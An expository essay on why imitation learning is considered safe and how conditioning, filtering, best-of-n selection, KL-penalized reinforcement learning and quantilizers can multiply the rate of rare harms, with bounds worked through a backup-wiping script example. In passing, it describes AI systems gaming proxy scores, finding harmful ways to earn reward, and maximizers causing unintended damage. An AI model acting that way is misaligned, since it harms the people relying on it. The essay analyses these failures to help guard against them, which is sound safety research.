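# How conditioning, filtering and selecting for outcomes weaken the safety guarantees of imitation

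## Why copying a human is thought safe, and how selection changes the copy

Imitation learning trains a system to copy people. The system learns from records of what people did (moves in a game, replies to customers, lines of code) and then produces similar behavior. Large language models are first trained this way, learning to continue a text as the people who wrote it would have. Several alignment researchers have argued that copying is among the safer uses of a powerful model, because if people almost never do some terrible thing, a good copy of them almost never does it either.

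Hardly anyone wants a typical copy, though. Users ask for an expert's answer and developers discard the failures, and both make the system behave less like the people it learned from. How much of the original safety remains is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematical part can be answered exactly in some cases.

The demonstrator is the person or population being copied, and the imitator is the model trained to reproduce their behavior. Neither does the same thing every time, so it is natural to describe each as a probability distribution over outputs. An output can be a single reply or a whole episode, such as a complete game.

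For example, a large pool of programmers might write maintenance scripts for a company's servers. Nearly all the scripts work, but one in a million wipes the company's backups. That fraction is the programmers' harm rate. An imitator trained on these scripts also has a harm rate. Its base distribution is the distribution of scripts it writes before anyone conditions it, or filters or selects from its output.

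### The guarantee

To say how good a copy is, one needs a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest gap, over all possible events, between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Suppose the programmers wipe the backups in one script out of a million, and the imitator does so in three out of a million. If wiping and not wiping are the only two outcomes, the distance is two in a million.

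Now suppose the demonstrator P does some harm with probability h, and the imitator Q lies within ε of P in total variation. The harm is one of the events A in the definition, so its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most ε:

Q(harm) ≤ h + ε

This proof covers every harm, including those nobody thought to list. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum essay on agents built by imitating recorded behavior, gives the example of people who never knock over a vase because they know that others dislike broken vases. A model trained on their behavior is unlikely to knock one over, whatever objective its developers have in mind.

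The bound adds ε to the harm rate, so where harms are rare, ε must be very small for the bound to be useful. If a copy is within one percentage point of the programmers, the bound still allows it to wipe the backups in just over 1% of cases, ten thousand times the programmers' own rate. A learned imitator also makes errors of its own, and Arbital's *Against mimicry* says that training a system to imitate a person gives no actual guarantee that it will do only what the person would.

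An informal version of the argument concerns motive more than distance. A commenter on Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives a reason for thinking imitation safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters score highly. According to the commenter, an imitator will not deliberately do what the demonstrator would not, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. The claim is limited to deliberate acts because a copy can still do something by mistake that its demonstrator would avoid. But the goal of matching the demonstrator gives it no reason to seek out such acts.

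Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a similar formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner starts with no knowledge, acts in a world that never resets, and hands decisions back to the demonstrator when its candidate models make different predictions. If those candidates include the true demonstrator, events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also explain that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should cause much more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people tolerate mishaps with a one-in-ten chance, but truly devastating events stay below a 1% chance in a world run mostly by humans.

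### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Total variation compares probabilities by subtracting them, but dividing them is more informative for rare harms. The density ratio of an output x is Q(x)/P(x), or how many times as likely x is under the new distribution Q as under the old one P. If selection raises the rate of backup wipes from one in a million to one in 10,000, the density ratio of a wipe is 100, and that of a harmless script is slightly under 1. If no output's density ratio exceeds C, no harm can become more than C times as frequent.

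Two averages of the density ratio come up constantly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of its logarithm, taken over the new distribution:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q changes its value, and the difference matters for safety. Suppose the demonstrator (P) uses two harmless phrasings equally often and the imitator (Q) uses only the first. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the imitator gives zero probability to a phrasing the demonstrator uses.

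Suppose instead that the demonstrator never wipes the backups and the imitator does so once in a million scripts. KL(P‖Q) is then about a millionth of a nat, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite. A finite KL(Q‖P) therefore rules out acts the demonstrator would never perform, though the imitator may still lack some of the demonstrator's habits. Cohen and colleagues bound KL(Q‖P) and draw the same conclusion. The usual training objective for language models, which rewards the model for giving high probability to what people wrote, minimizes KL(P‖Q) instead.

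The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, this time over the old distribution:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)²

Squares grow much faster than logarithms, so chi-squared increases more than measures based on logarithms when a rare output becomes common. The table applies every measure to the two-outcome case, with a harm rate that starts at one in a million.

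| Measure | Harm rate rises to 1 in 10,000 | Harm rate rises to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of the harmful outcome | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total variation | 0.000099 | 0.000999 |
| KL, new distribution first (nats) | 0.00036 | 0.0059 |
| KL, old distribution first (nats) | 0.000094 | 0.00099 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0098 | 0.998 |

Total variation stays below 0.001 even when the harm becomes a thousand times as frequent. Between the two columns, the KL divergence with the new distribution as its first argument grows about 16-fold, and chi-squared grows about 100-fold. A small total variation or KL divergence therefore gives little assurance that a single very rare event hasn't become much more frequent.

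Whether a given increase is acceptable depends on the safety margin, which is the factor by which the harm rate could grow before it exceeds what is tolerable. If the company can tolerate one wiped backup in 10,000 scripts, its margin is 100. The increase in the table's first column equals that margin, and the increase in the second is ten times the margin.

### Four ways of asking for more than a typical copy

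People give up some of this margin because a plain copy performs only about as well as its source. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* illustrates the problem using Breakout, an Atari game. Developers encode the game states, rewards and actions from recorded human games as tokens, the units a language model reads, and train a model called a decision transformer to predict the sequence. By default, the model mimics typical human play. If developers condition it on a high final score, it plays the moves it predicts a high-scoring human would make.

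This is return-conditioning, which means training a model on behavior labeled with its total reward, then asking for behavior with a high label. Conditioning restricts a distribution to the cases where some event holds and rescales the probabilities so that they again sum to one. The essay describes several ways to condition on reward. A developer can name a fixed reward that would be good enough, aim for a percentile of past rewards, say the 95th, or sample each course of action in proportion to its base probability times the exponential of its reward. The essay treats this last method as riskier, because an action with a very high reward can become likely even if it was very unlikely in the training data. The exponential weighting is also exactly what results from maximizing expected reward minus the KL divergence from the base distribution, so it links conditioning to the KL-penalized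 reinforcement learning that developers use to tune language models.

Prompting needs no reward labels. A language model given the opening of a document continues it as documents with that opening tend to continue, so a user who wants good code can begin with a comment attributing the file to an outstanding engineer. The model conditions on the comment rather than on the quality of the code, and the user hopes the two go together.

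In filtering, the developer discards model outputs that fail a test. Drawing repeatedly and keeping only an output that passes is called rejection sampling, and it amounts to conditioning on passing. Developers can also filter outputs before training and teach a model to imitate only those that pass. According to a comment under Christiano's post, OpenAI seems to have made text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, in roughly this way, by fine-tuning on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Another comment there describes a hybrid with return-conditioning, in which developers have people annotate a model's outputs, put the word "GOOD" in front of the best ones, retrain on the annotated set, and then ask for outputs that begin with that word.

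Best-of-n selection draws n outputs, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It requires no minimum score, so it always returns something, and the user chooses n without choosing a level of quality. A thousand draws will include at least one script from the top thousandth of the distribution about 63% of the time.

According to the essay, a model that merely imitates has a ceiling near the best human performance in its data, and all four operations bring it closer to that ceiling. They also complicate the comparison between imitation and RLHF. Christiano thinks RLHF is probably not less safe than imitation or conditioning for models of equal usefulness, though he calls the question complicated and suspects that the differences are small and need empirical study. According to a reply in the discussion that is more critical of conditioning, asking a model of web text "What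 action leads to consequence X?" is "radically less safe than predicting demonstrations in the lab" and, if it does improve capabilities, leads to almost all the same difficulties as RLHF.

Another participant defended conditioning by arguing that it changes only the model's inputs, not its training objective, so the model remains an honest predictor. Both points can be true, because a perfectly honest predictor conditioned on a rare subset of human behavior predicts what is in that subset, which may be more harmful on average than human behavior as a whole.

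### A rare harm and a demand for rare quality

The company with the server scripts wants better scripts than its programmers usually write. It scores each script by how fast it runs and asks the imitator for a speed that only one script in a thousand reaches. Speed is a proxy score, an imperfect measure of quality that is easy to compute. The harm rate is still one in a million and the safety margin still 100.

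If fast scripts wipe the backups exactly as often as slow ones, selecting for speed leaves the harm rate unchanged, and the company gets faster scripts with no added risk. But a script can also be fast because it skips the check that protects the backups. The wipes are then concentrated among the scripts the company selects, and selecting the fastest one in a thousand can raise their rate by a factor of up to 1,000, ten times what the margin allows. Either can happen even if the imitator is a perfect copy, because the result depends on how harm and speed are related in the programmers' behavior, which the basic guarantee does not cover.

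An act with zero probability in the base distribution still has zero probability after any conditioning. The danger comes from acts that are rare but possible, which in a large population of demonstrators probably include most things a person can do with a keyboard.

Proofs can establish the largest factor by which a given kind of selection can multiply the probability of harm, and when selection reaches that limit. They cannot show whether harmful outputs get higher scores in practice, so researchers run controlled experiments that vary the selection, hold the model fixed and count the harms. A one-in-a-million harm takes about a million samples to appear once, so experiments tend to use more frequent harms, and applying their results to rarer ones is an extrapolation. Deployed systems produce the samples that experiments lack, because users constantly regenerate, rephrase and retry. However,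 nobody randomizes these users, and outside observers rarely know how often the harm would have occurred without the retries.

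## The exact cost of conditioning on an event of probability p

A company that accepts only scripts fast enough to rank in the top thousandth is conditioning on an event. The definition of conditional probability gives the effect on every possible output. Let P be the base distribution over scripts, E the event that a script is fast enough, and p = P(E). We assume throughout that the imitator copies the programmers perfectly, so P also describes the scripts they write.

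### The density ratio and the divergences

The outputs in E have total probability p, so rescaling them to sum to one multiplies each by 1/p:

Q(x) = P(x)/p if x is in E, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise

The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is therefore exactly 1/p for every output that meets the condition, so conditioning doesn't change the relative probabilities of these outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences about where potatoes were first cultivated. If a model gives the sentence with South America 100 times the probability of the one with Africa, and both meet the condition, the first is still 100 times as probable after conditioning.

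Rejection sampling produces the same distribution. The chance of rejecting k − 1 scripts and then accepting x is (1 − p)^(k−1) P(x), and summing over all k gives P(x)/p. The company draws an average of 1/p = 1,000 scripts for each one it keeps.

Every output that Q can produce has the same density ratio, so the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is just the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(1/p) = ln(1/p)

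For p = 1/1000 this is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. Chi-squared has one term for the survivors and one for the outputs that conditioning removes:

χ²(Q‖P) = p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)(0 − 1)² = 1/p − 1

That comes to 999. The total variation distance is 1 − p, or 0.999, because the two distributions differ most on E itself, which has probability p before conditioning and 1 after. A guarantee that adds this distance to the original harm rate is useless here, since the resulting bound is at least 0.999, so any assurance has to come from the ratio.

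With the arguments swapped, the KL divergence is infinite, because Q gives zero probability to the slow scripts that make up 99.9% of the programmers' output. The infinite value reflects only what the conditioned system has stopped doing, so it isn't a sign of danger, but it does matter for training. As Kim and colleagues point out, standard fine-tuning never pushes a token's probability to exactly zero, so a model fine-tuned on fast scripts will still write some slow ones.

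It is unusual for the average log-ratio to equal the largest one. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures, indexed by a number α called the order, that run from one to the other:

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence is the KL divergence at order 1 (taken as a limit), ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio at infinite order. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that it never falls as the order rises, and that for a conditioned distribution it is ln(1/p) at every order. KL is the average of the log ratio under Q, so it equals the log of the largest ratio only when the ratio is the same for everything Q can produce, which is true only of conditioned distributions.

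### The closest distribution that always satisfies the condition

There are other ways to get a system that writes only fast scripts. It could, for instance, repeat one fast script forever. Conditioning is the one that disturbs the base distribution least, and Kim and colleagues give a short proof. Let R be any distribution that produces only outputs in E. Since Q(x) = P(x)/p on E,

KL(R‖Q) = Σ R(x) ln(p R(x)/P(x)) = KL(R‖P) − ln(1/p)

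and so

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + ln(1/p)

KL divergences are never negative, so KL(R‖P) is at least ln(1/p), with equality only when R is Q. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated this kind of minimization as projecting a distribution onto a convex set, so the conditioned distribution is called the I-projection of P onto the set of distributions that always satisfy E. The last equation is analogous to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance.

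No training method can therefore guarantee top-thousandth speed for less than 6.9 nats. A method that guarantees it at 7.4 nats produces a policy half a nat away from the conditioned distribution. If one in a thousand scripts from the conditioned distribution wipes the backups, about 13% of the scripts from that policy may do so.

Some common procedures resemble conditioning but produce a different distribution. For example, developers often keep a word out of a model's output by setting its probability to zero at each step and rescaling the alternatives. Kim and colleagues explain that this differs from conditioning on the word's absence, which also makes the passages leading up to the word less likely. If the forbidden word is "malaria", conditioning lowers the probability of a sentence that begins "Mosquitoes raise the risk of", while step-by-step blocking lets the model begin that sentence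 and then find another ending.

The difference can be very large for a rare harm. Suppose half of all scripts open with a cleanup step, after which the programmers call a certain command in all but two in a million cases. In those two, they wipe the backups instead. Conditioning on the absence of the command leaves about half of all scripts and doubles the harm rate, from one in a million to two in a million. If the developer instead blocks the command when the model is about to write it, the model still opens half its scripts with the cleanup step, and each of those now wipes the backups.

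Training cannot always reproduce the conditioned distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, for some models and easily checked conditions, no efficient model that writes one token at a time has the conditioned distribution. They therefore train a model to come close to the target, then use rejection sampling to discard any output that fails the check. This requires far fewer draws, but the 1/p ratio now applies relative to the trained model rather than the original one.

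### How much more frequent a harm can become

Let H be the event that a script wipes the backups. A script that is both harmful and fast is in particular harmful, so P(H and E) is at most P(H), and

P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E) ≤ P(H)/p

Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand event can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in a thousand. Like the total variation bound, this inequality holds for every harm at once. The same bound holds for a quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, with q in place of p.

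For a harm that someone can name, Bayes' rule gives the exact rate:

P(H|E) = P(H) · P(E|H)/P(E)

The multiplier is P(E|H)/P(E), the share of harmful scripts that are fast enough divided by the share of all scripts that are fast enough. With p = 1/1000 and a base rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Share of harmful scripts that are fast enough | Multiplier | Harm rate after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
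| All | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One in ten | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand (independence) | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | 0 | Never |

Conditioning reaches the bound only when every harmful script passes the test. If harmful scripts pass less often than others, conditioning makes harm less likely. A safety filter is meant to be a test that every harmful script fails, which would remove the harm altogether.

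The company's margin is 100, so it can condition on any event with a probability of at least 1/100 without knowing how harm and speed are related. For rarer events, it needs evidence about P(E|H), the share of backup-wiping scripts that are fast enough. At p = 1/1000, it stays within the margin if that share is no more than one in ten. The share is easier to estimate than the harm rate, because the company can collect scripts that wiped backups in past incidents, time them, and count how many reach the required speed. The estimate depends on how representative those scripts are, and it covers no other kind of harm.

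### What a KL figure alone permits

Now suppose a supplier offers the company a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) and reports only that its KL divergence from the programmers is 6.9 nats. Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand event gives the same divergence, but knowing only the divergence gives the company much weaker assurance than knowing the policy came from such conditioning.

To find the worst case, sort all scripts into two groups, those that wipe the backups and those that don't. Give the harmful group probability q in place of its base rate h, and leave the proportions within each group unchanged. Csiszár (2006), in *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem*, uses this construction and notes that the KL divergence depends only on the group probabilities:

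KL = q ln(q/h) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − h))

Any other policy with the same q has at least this much divergence, because grouping outputs cannot increase divergence. Setting the expression to 6.9 nats, with h equal to one in a million, gives q ≈ 0.55, so a policy within the supplier's limit could wipe the backups more than half the time.

In this worst case, wiping becomes about 550,000 times as likely. Its log-ratio of 13.2, weighted by 0.55, contributes 7.3 nats. Every other script becomes 0.45 times as likely, which subtracts about 0.4 nats. Wiping the backups every time would require a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) identifies ln(1/h) as the general threshold at which a bound based on KL allows the event to be certain. The supplier's 6.9 nats is half of the 13.8 and allows wiping slightly more than half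 the time.

A simple formula comes close to the exact answer. The two-group divergence is at least q ln(1/h) − ln 2, so

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/h)

The harm rate enters only through its logarithm, so starting with a much rarer harm helps very little. The table gives the largest possible harm rate under three kinds of information, all matched to p = 1/1000.

| Base harm rate | Conditioning on a 1-in-1,000 event | Chi-squared at most 999 | KL at most 6.9 nats |
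|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.55 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000000001 | 0.000032 | 0.27 |

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that an action of base probability δ can reach a probability on the order of 1/ln(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, but only on the order of √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit. Russo also shows that imitating successful episodes produces exactly the policy with the largest first-order improvement possible within a chi-squared limit that the data determine. Russo's conclusion that exact success conditioning cannot cause a dangerous shift in behavior is too strong if the definition of success ignores a harm, because a harm that counts as success can still become 1/p times as frequent.

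Limits on the other Rényi divergences fall between these cases. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) contains a lemma that covers them all. If the divergence of order α is at most D, then

Q(H) ≤ (P(H) · e^D)^((α−1)/α)

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves an equivalent inequality that includes infinite order. In the script example, the expression in brackets is 1/1000. At infinite order the exponent is 1, and the inequality reduces to the conditioning bound. At order 2 the exponent is one half, which gives a bound of 0.032. As the order approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the lemma gives no information, so the KL column needs the two-group calculation.

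*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that a KL penalty ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. This is true if the KL divergence is small enough, but a divergence of 0.1 nats still permits a one-in-a-million harm to occur in 1.2% of cases. Conditioning with a divergence of 6.9 nats guarantees that the same harm occurs in at most one in a thousand cases. A KL bound alone would have to be below 0.006 nats to guarantee this. How a policy was produced therefore matters a great deal. Best-of-n selection, for example, has no fixed threshold, so its density ratio varies from output to output and needs a separate calculation.

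### Several conditions in a row

The company might go on to ask for scripts that are clearly commented as well as fast. The probability of meeting both conditions is the probability of the first times the probability of the second among outputs that meet the first:

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) · P(E₂|E₁)

When two conditions are applied in turn, their density ratios multiply and their nats add. The second probability must be measured among the scripts that are already fast. If half of all scripts are clearly commented but only one in ten of the fast ones is, the second condition adds 2.3 nats rather than 0.7. The total is then 9.2 nats, and the harm bound rises to one in a hundred.

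Mild conditions add up. A developer who keeps the faster half of a model's scripts, trains a perfect copy on them and repeats this ten times has conditioned on an event of probability 1/1024, which is close to keeping only the fastest script in a thousand once. Selecting at intermediate steps can have an even larger effect. If an episode has 20 steps and the developer redraws each step until it passes a test that half of all candidates pass, the surviving episodes become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is then 13.9 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million harm certain. If the developer tests only the finished episode and half of all episodes pass, the divergence is 0.7 nats.

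KL limits don't chain in general. Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which a trusted person never performs some act, while a model of that person and a policy derived from the model both perform it with the same tiny probability. The person's divergence from the model is tiny and the policy's is zero, yet the policy's divergence from the person is infinite. Bounds on the density ratio do chain. If no output is more than C times as likely under the model as under the person, then after conditioning the model on an event of probability p, no output is more than C/p times as likely as under the person.

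### KL-penalized reinforcement learning as soft conditioning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution, where β sets how much reward must be gained to justify moving away. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with the penalty the best policy is

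Q*(x) = P(x) e^(r(x)/β)/Z

where r is the reward and Z rescales the total to one. The proof resembles the one for conditioning. For any policy Q, the quantity being maximized equals β ln Z − β KL(Q‖Q*), which is largest when Q is Q*. In Bayesian terms, P is the prior, the exponential weight is the evidence and Q* is the posterior. Conditioning is the case in which the weight is 1 inside E and 0 outside it, and Z is then p. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the idea to alignment more broadly, as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

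With a pass-or-fail reward, soft conditioning changes the policy less than full conditioning does. Suppose a fast script gets a reward of 1 and a slow one gets 0. At β = 0.145, the optimal policy writes fast scripts half the time, each fast script is 500 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 2.8 nats. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches full conditioning, and the factor of 500 rises toward 1,000 without exceeding it.

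A graded reward has no such limit. The policy that wipes the backups 55% of the time is optimal when the reward is 1 for wiping them and 0 for anything else, and β is about 0.071. No developer would choose that reward, but a speed score comes close to it if scripts that skip the backup check are far faster than all others.

We can recover a harm bound by turning the soft condition into a hard one. Suppose we draw scripts from the base distribution and keep each one with probability e^((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept scripts follow Q* exactly, and no script's probability rises by a factor of more than one over the overall acceptance rate. In the 55% example the acceptance rate is about one in 550,000, so the bound allows a harmful script to become about 550,000 times more likely, a danger that is not apparent from the 6.9 nats. Russo similarly uses a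 weighted coin flip to turn graded returns into pass-or-fail labels.

All this describes the optimum, which training may not reach, so Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. They also concede that the Bayesian view doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

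### Roots in information theory

The identity KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p) is much older than language models. Information theorists use it in reverse, to find the probability of a rare event from a divergence. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) begins proofs of several classical results with it. These results describe how quickly the probability of an unusual sample shrinks as the sample grows. Yu credits one of these proofs to a 1984 paper by Csiszár and notes that James Massey had used essentially the same technique in 1974.

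One of these results, Sanov's theorem, explains why a KL figure is such a loose guide to individual harms. Roughly, the probability that n independent draws from P look like a sample from another distribution R shrinks as e^(−n KL(R‖P)). In a large batch of scripts from the base distribution, the probability that every script is among the fastest thousandth falls by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per script. The probability that 55% of them wipe the backups falls at the same rate, apart from factors that matter less as the batch grows. The two batches are therefore equally far from the base distribution in KL.

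Conditioning on the average score of a large batch also produces the exponential weights of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved that if many independent draws have a given average score, a single draw approximately follows the base distribution reweighted by e^(λh(x)), where h is the score and λ is chosen to produce that average. They trace the problem to Darwin and Fowler's 1922 work on how particles share a fixed total energy. Csiszár, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, extended the result to sequences in which each step depends on the one before.

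Hard conditioning therefore requires every script to be fast, while the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning behaves like one script from a batch that is fast on average. A few extreme scripts can account for much of the increase in that average. Van Campenhout and Cover's result holds only if the probability of extreme scores falls off quickly. They show that for the Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so common that it has no mean, conditioning on the batch average has almost no effect on a typical draw.

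## Quantilizers and the harm bound a cutoff preserves

A hard cutoff bounds the increase in any output's frequency far more tightly than a KL limit of the same size does. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI agent design that relies on this property. Taylor wanted an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market. If its objective doesn't mention market crashes, it has no reason to avoid causing one.

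Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by a proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each. Let P be the base distribution. Start from the highest-scoring action and add up base probabilities until the total reaches q. Then

Q(a) = P(a)/q for actions above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 for actions below it

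The action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most P(a)/q because the actions ranked at or above it have a total base probability of at least q. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that has nonzero base probability.

A simpler idea is satisficing, or accepting any action with a good enough score. MIRI's announcement raises the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build one as an agent sampling from the base distribution, so if humans would almost never build one, neither will the quantilizer.

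### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that the proxy score leaves out. Taylor assumes that this is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most P(a)/q for every action,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) c(a) = E_P[c]/q

The expected hidden cost of a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If c is 1 for scripts that wipe the backups and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the harm rate, and the bound is the same one that holds for any conditioning. Taylor's version also covers harms of different severity.

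Suppose the company picks at random from the fastest tenth of its scripts, so q = 0.1. One script in a million wipes the backups, which costs $5 million, or an average of $5 per script. One in a thousand causes an outage costing $2,000, which adds $2. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is therefore $7 per script, and the quantilizer's is at most ten times that, or $70. If all the scripts that wipe the backups are in the fastest tenth, but outages are unrelated to speed, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is $52. A maximizer would run the fastest script every time, and if that script wipes the backups, the hidden cost is $5 million per run.

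A smaller q gives faster scripts but allows more hidden cost. The table adds some invented savings from speed.

| Fraction q | Average saving per script | Largest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $50 | $7 | $43 |
| 0.5 | $80 | $14 | $66 |
| 0.1 | $200 | $70 | $130 |
| 0.01 | $400 | $700 | −$300 |

Of these, q = 0.1 has the best guarantee. If speed saved nothing, imitation would be best. The factor of 1/q holds for any base cost, but the company needs to estimate that cost to choose q well.

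### In what sense a quantilizer is the best choice

Taylor also proved an optimality result. Suppose the company knows only that hidden costs are never negative and that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k. For any policy S, the worst case puts all of the cost on the action whose probability S raises by the largest factor. Call this action b. It costs k/P(b), everything else costs nothing, and the expected cost of S is

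k · S(b)/P(b)

To keep the worst case at or below k/q, a policy therefore cannot raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q over the base distribution. If a policy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, its worst-case harm is unbounded. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score within the 1/q limit. It gives the top-scoring action its full allowance of P(a)/q, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

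Of the policies that guarantee at most N times the base distribution's harm, the quantilizer has the highest average score. A commenter on the introductory forum post *explained simply quantilizers* writes that being a quantilizer is the only way to guarantee this bound, but the base distribution also meets it.

Another commenter asks why a quantilizer picks at random rather than always taking the action at the 95th percentile. If people take that action once in a million times, always taking it makes it a million times as frequent, and the expected harm from it grows by the same factor. Someone else suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the extremes. That band has the same base probability as the top tenth, so sampling from it can still multiply expected harm by up to 10, and the average score is lower. Leaving out the very top can still make sense if there is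 reason to think the proxy rapidly becomes less reliable there.

In a related proposal, the agent maximizes its average score minus a penalty proportional to the Rényi divergence of order α of its policy from the base distribution. When α is 1, this is KL-penalized reinforcement learning. When α is infinite, the penalty depends only on the largest density ratio, and the best policy is a quantilizer. Values in between give the agent more freedom than a quantilizer, but with a weaker guarantee.

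Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku puzzle, but the AI can't solve it the way the person does, so its imitation of the person usually fails. At infinite order, the agent will usually fail too, unless the penalty is very small. At a finite order, it can solve the puzzle more often, but with little assurance that it does so in a humanlike way. The infinite-order penalty is also hard to estimate, because it depends on a single worst output, which a sample may not contain.

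### What the guarantee assumes

MIRI warns in its announcement that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. A tenfold increase in harm may be acceptable if the harm was small to begin with, but probably isn't if it was large. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment in which one state displays the highest possible reward but is really worth nothing, and nearly every action leads there. Sampling from the high-reward policies doesn't help, because they all lead to the same corrupt state. Taylor's theorem still holds, but the base harm is already large because an agent acting at random would spend most of its time in that state.

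The base distribution must also have some variety. A very accurate model of one person in one situation might predict a single action with near certainty, and then the top tenth of the distribution would be the same as the whole.

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of all ordinary actions do $1 million of unforeseen good and half do $1 million of unforeseen harm. People acting normally break even on average, but a quantilizer whose high-scoring actions all come from the harmful half does $1 million of harm every time.

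Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extended Taylor's theorem to cover hidden benefits. If the demonstrator's average hidden reward is at least −k and no single action has a hidden reward above c, then a quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.1 the possible loss is 10k + 9c. The 9c term arises because the quantilizer may stop taking the actions whose hidden benefits offset the demonstrator's mistakes. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, Carey proves that either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

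The guarantee in Carey's theorem requires hidden cost to be bounded below. A single action can be arbitrarily costly as long as the demonstrator takes it rarely enough to keep the average cost small. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) incorrectly writes that hidden cost must be bounded above.

### Many decisions in a row

If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the factors multiply, as they do with any selection at intermediate steps, and a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q.

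A two-step game shows how much the agent's score gains from the extra risk of quantilizing each step separately. In each step, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform. Quantilizing each step at q = 1/8 means always picking numbers above 0.875, for an average total of about 1.88. Each such pair is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole at q = 1/8 means sampling from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average total is then about 1.67, and no pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

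Step-by-step selection is less dangerous when hidden harms add up across steps and each step's harm depends only on the action taken in that step. Taylor's bound then applies to each step separately, so the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the base total. The factor of (1/q)^T matters for harms that depend on a combination of actions.

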